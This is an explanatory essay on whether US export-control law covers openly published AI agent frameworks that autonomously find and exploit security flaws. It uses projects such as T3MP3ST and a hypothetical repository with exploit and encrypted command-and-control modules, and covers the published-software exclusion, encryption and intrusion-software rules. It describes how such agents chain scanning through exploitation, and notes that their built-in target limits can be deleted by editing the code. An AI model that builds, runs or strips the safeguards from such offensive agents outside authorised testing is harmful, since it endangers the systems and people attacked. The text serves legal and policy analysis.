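# Export control and jurisdiction over openly published autonomous agent code

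## Open agent code with hacking ability, and how export control works

Export control law limits which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country or pass into foreign hands. In the United States it started with weapons, spread to commercial products during the Second World War, and now covers a long list of dual-use items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses, such as semiconductors and encryption software. Typically, a company that wants to sell a product to a foreign customer checks a government list and applies for a licence if the sale needs one.

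Programmers now post open agent code online for free, including software that lets an AI model search computer systems for security flaws and exploit them with little human help. Anyone can download it without placing an order, and the author usually doesn't know who uses it. By November 2026, hackers were using one such program, ARTEX, against organisations around the world, as Sabin reported in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (2026). The company behind another, CyberStrikeAI, had withdrawn its open version by then, but independent copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Whether a state can use export-control law to govern this kind of software is a hard question, partly because the law developed around shipments and partly because the software itself is unusual.

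### What an agent framework is

An agent framework is software that lets an AI model plan steps, run tools and act on the results with little or no human direction. The operator supplies a target and an objective, which the framework passes to the model with a description of the available tools. The model proposes a step, and the framework runs it and returns the output so that the model can propose the next one. This repeats until the objective is met or the framework reaches a preset limit. Larger frameworks run several copies of a model at once, give each a role, and keep a shared record so that one copy can build on what another found. *When AI Becomes the Attacker*, a July 2026 analysis by the security firm Resecurity, describes roughly this design across the offensive frameworks it surveyed.

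Security professionals have used automated tools for decades in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. An ordinary tool does one job. A scanner runs a fixed set of checks and prints a list, and a person decides which entry looks promising and picks the next tool. When something unexpected happens, the script stops. An agent framework does the work the person did between tools. It often runs the same scanners, and it is new more because it chooses the sequence and recovers from failures than because it uses new attack techniques. The boundary between ordinary tools and agent frameworks is not sharp. PentestGPT, one of the programs in the survey, advises a human tester who still runs everything by hand, whereas PentAGI runs the tools itself.

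The framework is also separate from the model. A model is a very large set of learned numbers that turns input text into output text, and by itself it cannot contact a server or start a scanner. In *Let It Hack* (2026), researchers built a framework that ran entirely on local machines, connected it to openly available models, and gave no human help after launch. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family carried out several real exploits against a standard test environment, which is much easier to attack than a defended company network. The researchers could swap one model for another and keep the same framework.

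Control lists describe items by their technical features, which assumes that an item has a capability and keeps it when exported. An agent framework's capability depends on the code in the repository, third-party tools that have been public for years, and a model that may run on another company's servers. Without the model, the framework does almost nothing. A regulator who wants to control "the hacking tool" therefore has to decide which of these components counts as the tool.

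### A real specimen: T3MP3ST

In early July 2026 a researcher using the pseudonym elder-plinius released T3MP3ST on GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code. T3MP3ST has no AI model of its own. Antipov (2026) reported in *Скачал с GitHub, указал цель — и вот твой ИИ-агент уже взломал Пентагон*, for the Russian outlet SecurityLab, that it coordinates copies of whichever AI coding assistant the user already has, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and directs them from reconnaissance through exploitation to a written report. Its design divides the work among eight roles, including scanning, gaining entry, moving through a network, collecting data and hiding traces. At release, the reconnaissance module was stable and tests had confirmed that the loop worked for a single exploiting agent, but the coordination of several agents at once was still experimental.

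T3MP3ST solved 90.1% of 104 web-hacking exercises at the first attempt, compared with about 85% for XBOW, the company that made them. According to Resecurity, however, an audit found that 39 of the exercises no longer build on a clean system, and in a separate comparison of nine frameworks with ten models, three frameworks solved 101 or 102 of the 104. Scores on these exercises therefore depend heavily on the set-up. A better test used ten real vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, so the model could not have memorised them. Antipov reported that a single agent named the exact file, line and type of flaw in eight cases. The project's documentation later put the strict figure at four, though the full system found all ten.

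T3MP3ST's built-in network tools refuse to contact public machines outside the chosen target, and its most dangerous functions need explicit approval. The developer presents it as a tool for authorised testing, research and education. But its licence, the open-source AGPL-3.0, lets anyone change and redistribute the code if they pass on the source under the same terms. Because users can edit the code to delete the safeguards, regulators can best think of them as default settings.

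### The test repository

Real projects make awkward legal examples, since their contributors live in several countries and their contents change from week to week. A fixed, invented one is easier to reason about. In this example, which will be called the test repository, a maintainer who is an American citizen living in the United States writes an agent framework and posts the source code on GitHub under a permissive licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and pass on the code with almost no conditions. The maintainer charges nothing, requires no registration and does not know who downloads it. The repository has six parts:

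1. a control loop that calls a model, runs the step the model proposes and returns the result;
2. instructions to the model, written in plain English;
3. wrappers that let the loop run existing scanners;
4. a module that selects or writes exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a security flaw;
5. a module that delivers the exploits and controls the compromised machines over an encrypted channel;
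6. a script that downloads open weights, the learned numbers of a model that its developer has released for anyone to run, from another host.

T3MP3ST has counterparts to most of these parts, but it can use an assistant the user has already installed, whereas the test repository fetches weights. The parts differ greatly in legal character. Part 2 is prose that could be printed in a magazine. Part 3 makes tools that are already public easier to use. Parts 4 and 5 come closest to what control lists describe, and the encryption in part 5 is subject to its own rules. Part 6 may be only a few lines long, but the other parts don't work without the weights it fetches, which may come from a different developer in a different country.

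### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern American civilian and dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS's *Part 734* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner", which includes sending an email attachment. It defines a reexport as a transfer from one foreign country to another, which the regulations also cover.

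Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person is a "release", and a release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run. For example, if the exploit module (part 4 of the test repository) were a controlled item that the maintainer kept private, letting a French student in Boston read its source code on a screen would be a deemed export to France.

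For most software, an export is a transmission or a disclosure. BIS has a broader rule for encryption software under a particular entry on the control list. Making that software available on a website that people abroad can reach also counts as an export, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer.

These rules apply only to items "subject to the EAR", meaning items within BIS's jurisdiction. By default, this covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made products that have American content or derive from American technology. BIS excludes several categories, including "published" software, which roughly means software available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Excluded items need no EAR licence, regardless of what they can do.

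### Lists, licences and exceptions

An exporter does not need a licence for every item subject to the EAR. Whether the exporter needs one depends on further facts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* covers in 29 steps.

The exporter first classifies the item. The Commerce Control List groups controlled items under Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), such as 4D004, where 4 stands for computers and D for software. Many entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists, which each member applies through its own law. Each ECCN has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. The exporter then looks up the destination country in a table called the Country Chart, which has columns for the reasons for control. A mark in the country's row under any of the item's reasons means that the export needs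 a licence. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99, and most exports of EAR99 items need no licence.

If the chart requires a licence, a licence exception may remove the need to apply for one. Licence exceptions are standing permissions for certain kinds of item, destination or user, each with its own conditions. If no exception applies, the exporter has to apply to BIS or give up the export.

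A second group of controls applies regardless of the list and depends on who is involved and what they intend. Exporters need permission to send even an EAR99 item to a prohibited user, for a prohibited use, or in many cases to an embargoed country. One of these rules, on the activities of "U.S. persons", applies even when the software is public. It bars them from supporting specified weapons programmes and military-intelligence users, and "support" includes servicing. A maintainer who helped a listed foreign intelligence service install the test repository could break this rule, even though the code itself was outside the EAR.

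BIS reduces the inquiry to five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. A diligent company selling machine tools can find out all five, but the maintainer of the test repository can know only the first. BIS's guidance on knowing one's customer is similarly hard to apply. It tells exporters to look into "red flags" such as an order that does not suit the buyer's business, but a public download involves no order and no buyer in any useful sense.

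### Who decides, and what a violation costs

Three American regimes sit side by side. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, lays them out by statute and agency, in substance as follows.

| | Dual-use items | Military items | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| Agency | BIS, in the Commerce Department | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, in the State Department | Office of Foreign Assets Control, in the Treasury |
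| Rules | EAR | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | Sanctions regulations |
| Main list | Commerce Control List | United States Munitions List | Lists of sanctioned parties |

Whether Commerce or State has jurisdiction matters a great deal because State's rules, the ITAR, are stricter. The ITAR mainly cover items made for military use, and Cremean places commercial cybersecurity tools under ECRA even though attackers can use them for hacking. By that reasoning, the test repository falls under Commerce's jurisdiction, if it falls under either.

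Under the Commerce system, exporters classify their own products, and BIS must provide a classification to anyone who requests one. A mistaken classification does not excuse exporting without a required licence. A BIS classification also does not settle whether the item is subject to the EAR, so a maintainer who asked for an ECCN would still have to answer that question.

The penalties are so heavy that a volunteer would take even a weak claim of jurisdiction seriously. Under ECRA, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The administrative penalty, which needs no criminal trial, is at most $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the *Penalties* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*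 (2026) explains that this figure, set in January 2025, still stands because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment. The ITAR maximum is more than three times as high. In 2024 it was at least $1,238,892, compared with $364,992 under the EAR, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). BIS can also deny a person export privileges.

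BIS usually pursues paid transactions with customers the company could have identified, as two recent cases show. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a settlement of about $252 million with Applied Materials over chip-making equipment, exactly twice the value of the sales. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million after BIS alleged that it had reason to know a Chinese customer was an alias for a military university on a US restricted list. For a free download, twice the transaction value is zero, so the fixed sum would apply, and the total would depend on whether BIS counted one violation for the posting or one for every copy that went abroad.

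### The order of the questions

Cremean concludes that because open-source models are available to anyone, it is impossible to subject them to export controls. That may turn out to be right for agent code too, but it joins a legal point to a practical one. The law might place public code outside a regulator's authority, or it might grant the authority and leave the regulator unable to retrieve the copies. A lawyer advising the maintainer of the test repository would separate these, and would begin as BIS's own steps do, with scope, since an early answer there can end the inquiry. The questions would run in this order:

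1. Is the code published? If it is, most of the repository falls outside the EAR, though the encrypted channel in part 5 needs separate treatment.
2. If some part remains inside, does a list entry describe it? The likeliest entries concern "intrusion software", broadly software that gets past a device's protections to take data or change how programs run.
3. Would a licence requirement for posting source code violate the constitutional protection of speech? Programmers and academics raised this objection to the American encryption rules in the 1990s.
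4. Does the answer change because the code is also a working tool, which a user can run without reading a line of it?
5. Whose law applies, when contributors, hosts and users are in different countries and a foreign developer can copy the whole project in seconds?
6. Can the government act without a list entry, for instance by writing to one company about one transaction?
7. Once the code is public, which people and companies can an order still reach?
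8. Which of the earlier disputes, over encryption programs, intrusion tools and computer files for making guns, is the right guide to a program that chooses its own next step?

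## When code counts as published

Section 734.3(b)(3)(i) of the EAR excludes published information and software. If the test repository qualifies, BIS has no jurisdiction over most of it, and the maintainer's lawyer does not need to analyze that part further under the EAR.

That protects a developer more than a licence exception would, since BIS still regulates an item exported under an exception. An ECCN applies only to items that are subject to the EAR, and published software is not. Even if BIS wrote a new entry that exactly described part 4 of the test repository, the exploit module, the entry would cover a private copy but not the copy on GitHub. A government that wants export controls on public agent code therefore has to change the definition of "published" or find a power that does not depend on it.

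### The definition, clause by clause

Unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS wrote this definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), and the government's online edition of the rule, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, shows it still in force in August 2026.

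"Unclassified" means that the government has not classified the material under the executive order on national security information. A volunteer's agent framework meets this condition unless a contributor put classified information into it. "Technology or software" covers both know-how and code, so there is no need to decide whether a file of instructions to a model is know-how or code.

Code is available to the public if people can access it, even if no one has downloaded it. During the rulemaking, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the website might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the code to stay up. Another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS reported both objections but confirmed that published software is outside the EAR.

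The words about further dissemination concern what recipients may do with their copies. According to BIS, neither copyright nor ownership of the disk or paper that carries the information counts as a restriction on dissemination. Open-source licences work through copyright, so their conditions, including the source-sharing condition in T3MP3ST's AGPL-3.0, do not stop code from counting as published.

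BIS then gives five examples, but the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive. The examples are subscriptions that anyone can take out, libraries open to the public, unlimited distribution at open conferences, public dissemination in any form, and submission of a manuscript or similar work with the intention of making it public. The fourth expressly includes posting on a public website, so it easily covers the test repository, which is on a public GitHub page under a permissive licence. Only the encryption in part 5 falls under a special rule.

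### Whether posting is itself an export

One objection is that the code was subject to the EAR while it was private and the upload made it available abroad, so the maintainer exports a controlled item an instant before the exclusion for published code can apply.

BIS rejected that argument in the questions and answers it issued with the 2016 rule, also called *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). It said that a researcher does not need a licence to send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign publisher, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Publishing something is therefore not a licensable export of it.

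The example concerns a scientific paper, and answers like it are guidance, which BIS can revise more easily than a regulation. Still, § 734.7 treats technology and software alike, and BIS took the same view of online posting long before GitHub existed. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, from the 2011 edition of the regulations, treats information as publicly available if its owner uploads it without charge to an electronic bulletin board open to any subscriber in a given community.

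The definition of "export" also suggests that posting code online is not ordinarily an export. BIS has a special rule that counts putting certain encryption software online as an export, which would be unnecessary if posting any software already counted. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, reads the general rule more broadly. Its *US Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* describes making software available for transmission abroad as an export, but reaches the same result because software that is published or intended for publication is not ordinarily subject to the EAR. For the maintainer of the test repository, the risk comes from what happens to the code before posting and from anything that stays private afterwards.

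### Whether BIS could narrow the exclusion

The exclusion is in the regulations rather than in ECRA, so removing it would not necessarily require an act of Congress. BIS explains in § 734.1(c) that Part 734 sets out how far it has used its legal authority and does not define the limits of that authority.

BIS's actions since 2018 are better evidence than § 734.1(c), which is older than ECRA and still refers to an earlier statute. In 2020 BIS added a paragraph that keeps certain computer files for making guns subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online, and it kept the older exception for encryption. Both would be hard to explain if ECRA put all published software beyond BIS's reach. By BIS's own account the exclusion is a policy choice, though a court could read the statute differently.

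BIS could also reverse that choice quickly. Most federal agencies must propose a rule and invite comments before adopting it. ECRA exempts export control rules from that procedure, and BIS relied on the exemption in *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), which took effect on the day it was published. In principle, BIS could amend § 734.7 tomorrow to keep agent frameworks with exploit modules subject to the EAR when posted.

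On its own, such a paragraph would change little, because code that no list entry describes would be EAR99 and would seldom need a licence. BIS would also have to write a list entry or some other licence requirement covering the code. It would face the constitutional objection that programmers raised over encryption in the 1990s, and its rules would differ from those of its allies. BIS noted in 2016 that its definition of "published" is substantially the same as those of the Wassenaar Arrangement and three other multilateral groups, which deal with nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological exports. A developer in another member state could keep posting code under the old definition.

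### Licences, gates and private copies

The definition is easy to apply to a public repository under a standard open-source licence. It is less clear how it applies to releases that are neither fully open nor fully closed, which developers of hacking tools often choose.

A source-available licence lets anyone read the code but withholds some of the freedoms of open source. OpenHunterAI's, for example, bars commercial use. This restricts use, whereas the definition of "published" concerns dissemination, and the licence relies on copyright, which BIS does not count as a restriction on dissemination. The closest rule is in BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, which treats encryption source code as publicly available even if developers must pay a royalty to sell products made with it. A ban on commercial use is hard to distinguish from that royalty requirement.

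Software probably still counts as published if its terms only protect the author's commercial rights, but not if they keep its contents secret. Similarly, a novel is published even though copyright forbids readers to reprint it, but a manual covered by a confidentiality agreement is not.

Price used to matter more than it does now. BIS's 2011 questions and answers give the example of a company that prints a technical handbook for about $500 a copy and sells it for about $15,000. The handbook is subject to the EAR because the price exceeds the cost of reproduction and distribution. The current text has no price limit, and one of its examples covers people who "purchase" the information. However, BIS described the 2016 wording as simpler but the same in scope, so a developer who sells code to anyone who wants it has a weaker case that the code is published than one who gives it away.

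A gated repository checks who users are before they can download. In its questions and answers, BIS has not said when such a gate stops code from counting as published, but it has addressed access limits at libraries and conferences. It considers a library open to the public even if the library controls access for physical security. It also considers an invitation-only scientific conference open if all technically qualified people are eligible, the organisers select attendees by competence or in order of application, and the audience may take notes. By analogy, a host that records each user's identity and then admits everyone has probably published the code. A host that admits only approved security firms and forbids them to share the code has not published it, because the public cannot get the code and the recipients cannot pass it on.

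This creates a perverse incentive to publish. A developer who limits a hacking tool to trusted users to reduce misuse keeps it within BIS's jurisdiction, and has to classify it and check whether foreign users need a licence. Releasing the same tool to everyone, including criminals, avoids both duties.

Code shared privately before release sometimes counts as published. Section 734.7(a)(5) covers work submitted to co-authors, reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research or conference organisers, at home or abroad, with the intention of making it public if it is accepted. This would probably apply if the maintainer sent the exploit module to a French co-author to check before a joint release. Sending it to a French company for a paid trial would not qualify merely because the maintainer planned to publish the code someday. Private beta testers are a less clear case. The list of examples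 is not exhaustive, so the maintainer could argue that testers resemble reviewers, but posting the code first would avoid the question.

Compiled code, or a binary, can count as published even though people cannot easily read it. The definition covers "software" without requiring source code, so a free binary that anyone can download is published even if its author keeps the source secret. BIS said in 2011 that a binary compiled from public source code is also public. Encryption software is the exception, and the status of its binaries usually depends on the source.

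Deleting a repository does not undo past exports. Publication depends on whether someone "has" made the code available, and BIS chose not to set a minimum duration. In its answers on research, BIS says that a decision to restrict publication "is not retroactive", though it may create a licence requirement for later exports. It is unclear whether code still counts as published if no public copy survives and the maintainer then sends it abroad privately. The wording of the definition favours the maintainer, but the answer on research suggests that BIS might treat the code as restricted again. The question seldom arises because other people's copies usually remain and keep the code public, as they did when CyberStrikeAI's owner withdrew its open version.

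A thief or a careless employee might also post code that the owner meant to keep private. When a commenter raised this during the rulemaking, BIS agreed that the definition does not cover posting by someone other than the rightful owner, and said that other laws do. This leaves the status of the leaked code open. BIS did settle who is responsible for the first disclosure. If someone breaks into a database and takes controlled technology, that person causes the release, not the owner.

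Private forks are probably the most common problem. A fork is a copy of a project that someone develops separately. Suppose a security company copies the test repository, improves the exploit module and keeps the new version to itself, as a permissive licence allows. The original remains published, but the company's version does not inherit that status. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* explains that an item is not publicly available merely because it contains or calls public open-source code. The result is a new item, which its owner has to evaluate as a whole. The guidance concerns encryption, but its reasoning applies more widely. The company would therefore have to classify its fork before sending it to an office abroad, and letting a foreign employee in the United States read the new source could be a deemed export. If the company published its changes, the ordinary rule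 would apply again.

### Research that is meant for publication

Universities rely on a related exclusion in section 734.8, which covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The 2015 proposal mentioned only "technology". BIS added "software" after 32 commenters objected, some noting that researchers may write their findings in a computer language.

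The exclusion protects work that is not yet public. If a university team builds an agent framework that it plans to release with a paper, foreign students can read the code during the project without a deemed export. In principle, any type of institution can qualify, including a company laboratory, if its researchers are free to publish. A sponsor may review the paper to protect its patents or its own confidential information, but if it can suppress the results, they are subject to the EAR.

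The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so controlled software that someone gives the team remains controlled. It also does not cover results the researchers decide to withhold. In its 2016 answers, BIS gives the example of an investigator who withholds part of the results from publication because of security concerns. That part becomes subject to the EAR, and the rest does not.

A security research team might publish its control loop and test results but withhold the module that writes working exploits, since releasing it could help attackers. The withheld module is then within BIS's jurisdiction, and the team has to classify it before sharing it with a colleague abroad. The rule is logical because export law exists to protect controlled secrets. But it also means that a cautious team takes on legal duties it could avoid by publishing everything, as with gated repositories.

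### Encryption and part 5

Encryption is the main category of published software that BIS treated differently. Under Section 742.15, BIS controls encryption software because of its ability to encrypt information, not because of any "informational or theoretical value" in the code. One odd result is that a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk can be.

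Under § 734.7(b), published software in ECCN 5D002, the main entry for encryption software, stays subject to the EAR unless it meets further conditions. Publicly available encryption source code is outside the EAR, and a developer now only has to notify the government if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", by emailing the code or its web address to BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator. The Linux Foundation describes the coordinator's email address as the National Security Agency's. Compiled code is also outside the EAR when the matching source code is public and meets the same conditions.

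When the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's rules in the mid-1990s, BIS kept jurisdiction over certain published encryption software. In *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), it gave up jurisdiction over two kinds of public object code: mass-market encryption programs that had gone through the required classification, and programs whose source code was public and had been reported to the government. BIS reasoned that no regulation restricted making such software public and that any user could download it once it was public, so jurisdiction over it had no effect on export policy. It therefore decided to stop using its "regulatory discretion" to keep that jurisdiction.

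BIS also noted that posting mass-market encryption software for free, anonymous download did not give the poster "knowledge" of a prohibited export or raise any red flags. The same reasoning would apply to someone who posts an agent framework.

Supporters of new controls could answer that BIS found it pointless to control public copies in 2011 because it had already chosen to let people publish them. If BIS restricted the act of posting, as it did with the gun files, the first copy would matter a great deal, even though BIS still could not control later ones. So the 2011 rule is good evidence that BIS saw little use in regulating downloads, but it does not show that BIS must allow uploads.

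In 2011, source code was still under a licence exception, and developers who relied on it had to email the government to say where the code was. BIS later moved the notice requirement to § 742.15(b), which puts qualifying source code outside the EAR. In the 2021 rule, it dropped the notice for standard cryptography and estimated that this would cut notifications about public encryption software by 80%. BIS's guidance page on public encryption items still describes the email as a general condition, but the regulation requires it only for non-standard cryptography.

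Non-standard cryptography means proprietary or unpublished encryption methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* notes that this is rare in open-source projects, since publishing the source also publishes the method. A developer who invents a cipher may therefore escape the definition by posting it, which makes the notice duty slightly circular. A cautious developer would still send the notice email, since it takes almost no effort.

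Part 5 of the test repository may count as encryption software even if it only calls an existing encryption library, because the definition can include code that merely activates encryption in another product, according to the Linux Foundation. If the maintainer uses a standard protocol such as TLS, which secures ordinary websites, and posts the source, part 5 is outside the EAR and no email is necessary. If the maintainer wrote a new cipher, the safe course is to send one email with the repository's address. Later changes to the code at that address need no further notice, but moving the code to another site requires a new one.

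If the maintainer posted only a compiled version of part 5 and kept the source private, the binary would remain subject to the EAR unless it qualified as mass-market software and went through the procedure for such software. While it remained subject to the EAR, making it available to people abroad would be an export unless the maintainer took adequate precautions. A company that put part 5 into a private product would also have to do its own assessment of that product's encryption.

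These rules depend on what the encryption does, regardless of whether the channel carries bank transfers or commands to a hacked computer. The most formally regulated part of the repository is therefore regulated for its encryption rather than for any danger it poses.

### Posting military items without permission

The State Department's rules, the ITAR, exclude information in the "public domain", a term that resembles "published" but depends more on how the information became public. According to Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea*, technical data escapes ITAR control only if someone releases it by a route listed in the regulations or with the State Department's explicit authorisation. Posting it without permission may therefore leave it controlled and may itself be a violation.

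The difference was already disputed when the two departments rewrote their definitions together. State's 2015 proposal for "public domain" included a provision that BIS's definition lacked, and thirty commenters wrote to BIS to oppose that provision. BIS replied that the objections concerned the ITAR and were outside the scope of its rule.

Publication can free an item from the EAR even without government approval, but under the ITAR a developer must first ask whether they had the right to publish it. If the test repository falls under Commerce, as Cremean's account of commercial cybersecurity tools suggests, posting it resolves most of the export-control question. But if a contributor had written the exploit module for a military customer, and it was on the United States Munitions List, the EAR exclusion would not help, because BIS's rules do not cover items under State's exclusive control.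 The maintainer could then be distributing controlled technical data worldwide under an ordinary open-source licence.

### Model weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

The download script in part 6 of the test repository and the weights it fetches are separate items, and each has to qualify as published separately. Weights that anyone can download and pass on meet the definition whether BIS calls them software or technology. Weights may not qualify if their developer approves users one by one and forbids sharing, even if the download script is public.

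In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created a control specifically for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger set of rules on advanced chips. The control, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models, whose developers do not release them, if training had used more than 10^26 computing operations. That was roughly double the training of the most advanced models at the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies if they met security conditions. Other applicants faced a presumption of denial.

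BIS left open-weight models out of the entry and also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The threshold for controlling closed models could therefore rise as open-weight models improved. The reasoning resembles that of the 2011 encryption rule, since withholding something from foreign users achieves little when they can download an equivalent.

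The rule also covered the equivalent of a private fork, in which a company trained an open model further and kept the result secret. According to Perkins Coie, the new weights were controlled if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the model's total, whichever was higher. For a model with a total of 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 10^26. Light adjustments of a public model, including most fine-tuning for a task such as hacking, would have stayed below the threshold even though they could change what the model would or could do.

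BIS also extended the control to closed weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to the EAR, but the requirements never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and BIS announced that month that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Part 734 still contained the provision on foreign-made weights in April 2026. BIS formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November 2026, which states that the rule "has never been enforced". It also adds controls on chips and on foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries.

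The rescission changes nothing for the test repository. The open weights that part 6 fetches were outside 4E091 while it existed, and they remain outside the EAR as long as they meet the definition of "published".

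## What the intrusion-software controls cover

A company that keeps a private, improved fork of the test repository has to check it against the Commerce Control List before sending it abroad. The entries most likely to apply originated in 2013, when the Wassenaar states agreed to control certain tools for breaking into computers. These entries all depend on the defined term "intrusion software".

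### The definition

Under the definitions that BIS maintains in the EAR, software must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat the "protective countermeasures" of a computer or other network-capable device. Second, it must take data from the device, change data on it, or alter "the standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

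Monitoring tools are products that watch what happens on a device, such as antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques for ensuring that code runs safely. BIS gives three examples. Data Execution Prevention stops a computer from running instructions stored in memory meant for data. Address Space Layout Randomization shuffles the layout of a program's memory so that an attacker cannot predict where its code and data are. Sandboxing confines a program to an isolated environment.

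An exploit that corrupts a browser's memory, gets around the randomized memory layout and runs the attacker's code meets both conditions for intrusion software, even if antivirus software would notice it. An attack that types a database command into a badly written web form and gets back the customer list is harder to classify, because it takes data but may not hide from a monitoring tool or defeat a countermeasure. Much web hacking is of this simpler kind, so an agent framework could be very good at breaking into websites and still produce little intrusion software.

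The definition of intrusion software excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run several operating systems on one machine), copy-protection software, and programs that owners install to track or recover their devices. It applies regardless of purpose or permission, so a tester's exploit and a criminal's exploit have the same status.

### Controls on the tools around the exploit

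Campaign groups had complained that repressive governments were using such software to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update*. The states wanted to make it harder for companies such as FinFisher and HackingTeam to supply those governments, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Both companies sold software for remotely hacking into phones and computers.

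The new entries control products that help a customer use intrusion software, including basic ones such as the software for administering it. They do not control the intrusion software itself, which is the program that the customer plants on a target's phone. The digital rights group Access Now illustrated this with the two companies' catalogues and manuals, and the legal website Just Security read the agreement the same way.

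Leaving intrusion software itself off the list has a practical advantage. If it were listed, a traveller with an infected laptop might be exporting a controlled item, and so might an antivirus company that sends malware samples to another.

The states did, however, control the know-how ("technology") for developing intrusion software. Officials involved in the drafting indicated to the campaign group Privacy International that they had never intended to catch legitimate research tools. In *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, the group still saw reason to worry about the entries on technology and development software.

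### From the 2015 proposal to the 2022 rule

The United States took more than eight years to turn the 2013 text into a final rule. BIS's first attempt, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence to send the new items anywhere except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS expressly included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software and described the controlled technology as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

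BIS planned to review some applications favourably, including those for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have applied a presumption of denial to applications for items that had or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the vendor does not yet know about. It could also have required applicants to provide the relevant source code.

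Almost 300 comments arrived. Commenters argued that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the technology control could cripple research. Much of the breadth came from the words "operation" and "communication with". For example, an antivirus company analyses captured malware by running it in a sealed environment and exchanging data with it, so its analysis system was arguably designed for "communication with" intrusion software. The technology control also affected researchers directly, since someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to explain privately how an attacker could exploit it.

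BIS did not amend the proposal. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 instead, and BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the three changes they obtained:

- The entries now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes an attacker's tools more closely than "operation" and "communication".
- The technology entry no longer covers know-how that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
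- The software entry no longer covers programs that only deliver basic updates with the owner's authorisation. An updater also changes how programs run on someone else's machine.

BIS adopted the revised text in an interim rule in October 2021 and, after a delay, put it into effect on 7 March 2022. It expected the effect to be minimal, with about 170 more licence applications a year and $2,520 in paperwork costs. These estimates were rough because BIS had no export data for the new entries and worked from figures for all telecommunications, computer and information services. One commenter said the cost was grossly underestimated, but nobody offered BIS another figure.

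The interim rule received 12 comments. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2022) on 26 May, BIS clarified who counts as a government customer and closed a gap for encrypted tools. It refused to widen the definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response, reasoning that much of the sharing commenters were worried about was not subject to the control.

### The entries and their exclusions

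Five entries now matter for agent code:

- **4A005** covers systems, equipment and components "specially designed" or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software.
- **4D004** covers software that does the same.
- **4D001.a** covers software for developing or producing 4A005 or 4D004 items.
- **4E001.a** covers technology for developing, producing or using those items.
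- **4E001.c** covers technology for developing intrusion software itself.

BIS controls all five for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The applicable national security column is marked for every country except Canada, so an exporter needs a licence or an exception for almost every destination.

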